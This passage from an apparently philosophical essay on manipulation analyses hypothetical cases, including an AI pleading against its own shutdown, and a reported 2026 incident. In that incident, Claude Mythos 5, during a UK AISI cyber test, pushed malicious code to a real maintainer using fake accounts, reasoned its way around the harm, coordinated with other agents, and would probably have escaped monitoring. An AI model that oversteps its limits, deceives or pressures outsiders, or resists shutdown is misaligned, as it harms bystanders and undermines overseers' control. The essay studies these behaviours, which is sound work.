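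0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

But the foreign state would have produced the posts in either case. If the reader knew this, she would give the posts a probability of 1 whether many people cared or few did, and her estimate would stay at 50%. She reasoned correctly from what she knew. The state has damaged the public's way of learning about its own opinions, because the posts people see no longer depend on those opinions.

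So the proposal can explain Amplified truth if we accept that a public process can go wrong while everyone in it reasons correctly. It also covers the silencing of critics, since the public then hears no criticism whether or not people agree with the government.

However, the proposal covers too much. A badly designed opinion poll also gives the public a false picture of itself, and an exhausted overseer may keep a faulty AI running because she missed a warning. People wouldn't normally call either one manipulation. We could exclude both by borrowing Pepp and colleagues' condition that the influence must happen partly because of its effect on people. The narrowing of tastes in Drifting feed does meet this condition.

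This helps with accidents but not with a candidate who wears a good suit to an interview. She wears it for its effect, and it may impress the panel whether or not she is good at the job.

Changes to people's goals cause a different problem. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* gives the example of someone whom an AI has brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible, and who then carries out a clever plan to make them. Given the new goal, the person responds to good reasons at each step of the plan. We could find damage only by saying that the goal itself should respond to reasons. That is plausible for paperclips, but less so for the user in Drifting feed who now watches only chess videos, since there may be no reasons that settle how much anyone should like chess.

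#### Honest plea

In Honest plea, the AI's arguments are true, sound and open. If the overseer weighs them properly, her decision responds to reasons, and the proposal seems to imply that nothing has gone wrong.

A defender could answer, and it seems rightly, that we have to look at more than one occasion. A fuel gauge that is stuck on "full" is broken even when the tank happens to be full. Likewise, if the AI would have pleaded to stay on no matter what faults it had, and kept quiet about them, the overseer's decision depends on the AI's goal even when the AI has no faults.

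A defence lawyer's conclusion is also fixed in advance, but this does not damage the trial, because the prosecution presents the other side and the jury hears both. This suggests that we can't judge the AI's plea by itself either. The overseer's decision may still respond well to reasons if she has independent test results and someone whose job is to argue for a shutdown, but it probably won't if the AI is her only source of information.

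Honest plea therefore doesn't refute the proposal, but the proposal has a result that some alignment researchers would reject. Soares and colleagues wanted an AI with no incentive to prevent its own shutdown, however well informed its overseer was. They had good reason, because a sufficiently capable AI might influence the test results and the overseer's colleagues too. An overseer's authority also doesn't depend on her having good reasons. If she orders a shutdown for no reason, a corrigible AI still lets her go ahead.

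Surgeon's frame raises a similar question about authority. Suppose the surgeon uses the reassuring wording only when an operation is the best option. His patients' decisions will then depend quite reliably on the medical reasons, but through his judgement rather than theirs. This counts as damage only if the decisions should respond to reasons through the patients' own thinking, because the decisions are theirs to make.

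Patricia Greenspan's view may help here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks manipulation is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the manipulator and the target, and that these terms vary. A surgeon owes his patients a fair account of the risks. A foreign government may argue with another country's citizens, but not while posing as three hundred of them. An AI owes its overseer an account of its own faults, which we do not expect of a salesman. If she is right, the cases share a common core, but we need to know the particular relationship to say what went wrong in each.

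### Is three the right number?

Even if there are several hazards, there may not be exactly three. Guilt trip and Surgeon's frame both interest philosophers and affect one person, but Guilt trip works by open pressure and Surgeon's frame by a hidden bias. Telling the patient about the bias might protect her, while telling you about the sulking would not protect you. If hazards are distinguished by their causes and remedies, the cases that interest philosophers already include at least two.

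The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the possibility that trickery and pressure are "two irreducibly different forms of manipulation", but recommends accepting this only reluctantly, after a serious attempt to find something they have in common. This is sensible advice for understanding the concept, but it is less important for protecting patients, because a hospital can deal with frightening statistics and bullying doctors separately without deciding whether they are the same kind of thing.

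Alignment research also covers at least two hazards, because retraining can correct a recommender but may not correct an AI that steers its engineers. Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) includes both fake accounts, which add false signals to public debate, and harassment, which keeps real people from speaking. Removing accounts addresses the fake ones but does little for a journalist who is afraid to publish.

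The number of hazards depends on how we count them. If we count by victim, there are roughly three, because the harm falls on a person, a public or those who depend on an overseer. If we count by whether somebody planned the influence, there are two, and Drifting feed and Amplified truth belong to different ones. If we count by remedy, there are at least five. Cohen would probably object to counting at all, because he thinks that cases of manipulation shade into each other and into ordinary influence. Sapir Handelman pictures influence as a space with rational persuasion, lying and coercion at its edges, and a further dimension for how much control the influence exerts. We can place a case in such a space, but the space has no built-in boundaries between one hazard and another.

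Some philosophers would also remove Drifting feed from the list. Sven Nyholm describes the effects of technologies as "manipulation-like", which reserves "manipulation" for agents with intentions. This would change what we call the hazard, but the feed's users would still need protection.

The division into three hazards is therefore only a convenience. It matches the three fields that happened to take up the word "manipulation", and it is useful mainly as a reminder to ask about the public and the overseer as well as the individual. For most practical purposes, it is better to follow Barnhill's advice and name the feature that is causing the problem.

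### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally limit its use for cyberattacks. It acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

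Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Nobody had told it to deceive them. UK AISI's August *Incident Report* calls the deception a by-product of pursuing the task. A mistake in the instructions may have contributed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic as saying that the instructions had wrongly ruled out the intended solution, which made the exercise very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI saw similar conduct in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

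#### What philosophers would record

Philosophers would see an attempt to trick the maintainer, since the fake accounts made one AI look like several people. The fake accounts also applied social pressure, so the incident fits both the trickery and pressure definitions of manipulation. Because the maintainer did not give in, Susser and colleagues would call it attempted manipulation at most.

The model's intent is harder to determine. It often wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. If this was an honest mistake, the model was like someone who lies to what he thinks is a recorded voice and then learns that a person was listening.

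Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. The model kept track of its progress through a written summary of its earlier work, and the researchers added information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would cause harm and was outside the task. It still went ahead in every replay they observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 replays.

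A person who behaved like this would be at least reckless, which is enough for manipulation on Baron's view. It is less clear what to conclude about the model, because definitions that depend on the manipulator's beliefs are hard to apply when the model's answers suggest one belief and its actions another.

#### What security analysts would record

Security analysts would recognise the method, because using several invented identities to support one submission is close to what the EEAS calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. They would also see signs of a larger network, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind.

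The incident was not FIMI, because no foreign actor directed it and it did not threaten a political process. Analysts usually infer a planner from repeated methods, which could have misled them here. They would have been right that the accounts were part of a plan, but they would probably have looked for a criminal group or a government behind it. There was no hidden sponsor, because the task came from the institute, which had not wanted or expected it to be completed this way.

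#### What alignment researchers would record

Alignment researchers would ask why the model came to behave this way. It expected the maintainer's approval to help it complete the exercise, so it could gain by changing the maintainer's mind. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours completing tasks had also biased its reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too.

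A bias that always favours continuing the task is good evidence for what the researchers call "motivated reasoning". The evidence that training caused it is weaker. The researchers lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model, and they describe their evidence on this point as relatively indirect.

Given the chance to complete a task by deceiving someone, some models do so more often than others. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while six other models did so in 8% or fewer. These figures may not reflect how the models would behave outside a test, because GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and Anthropic's newer models, which attacked much less, more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment.

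Strictly speaking, the model did not steer an overseer. The maintainer had authority over the software but not over the model, and UK AISI found no attempt to attack the institute's own systems. But the model's excuses could mislead the people responsible for it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify it. This could happen even if the model was not trying to influence anyone at Anthropic, so a definition limited to steering would not cover it.

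#### One event, several remedies

The proposed common core describes the attempt on the maintainer well. Whether to accept code should depend on what the code does, but the fake accounts would have supported this code even though it was malicious. In this respect they resemble the accounts in Amplified truth, though different actors ran them for different reasons.

The common core is less useful for deciding what to change. UK AISI responded with tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and checks that the intended solution works. These measures protect outsiders from a model under test but don't reduce its tendency to deceive them. Anthropic would have to change how it trains the model to do that. Maintainers need to judge code without relying on how many accounts support it, regardless of whether the accounts belong to an AI, a criminal or a foreign state. All three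 remedies apply to this one incident, so different remedies alone don't show that there are different hazards.
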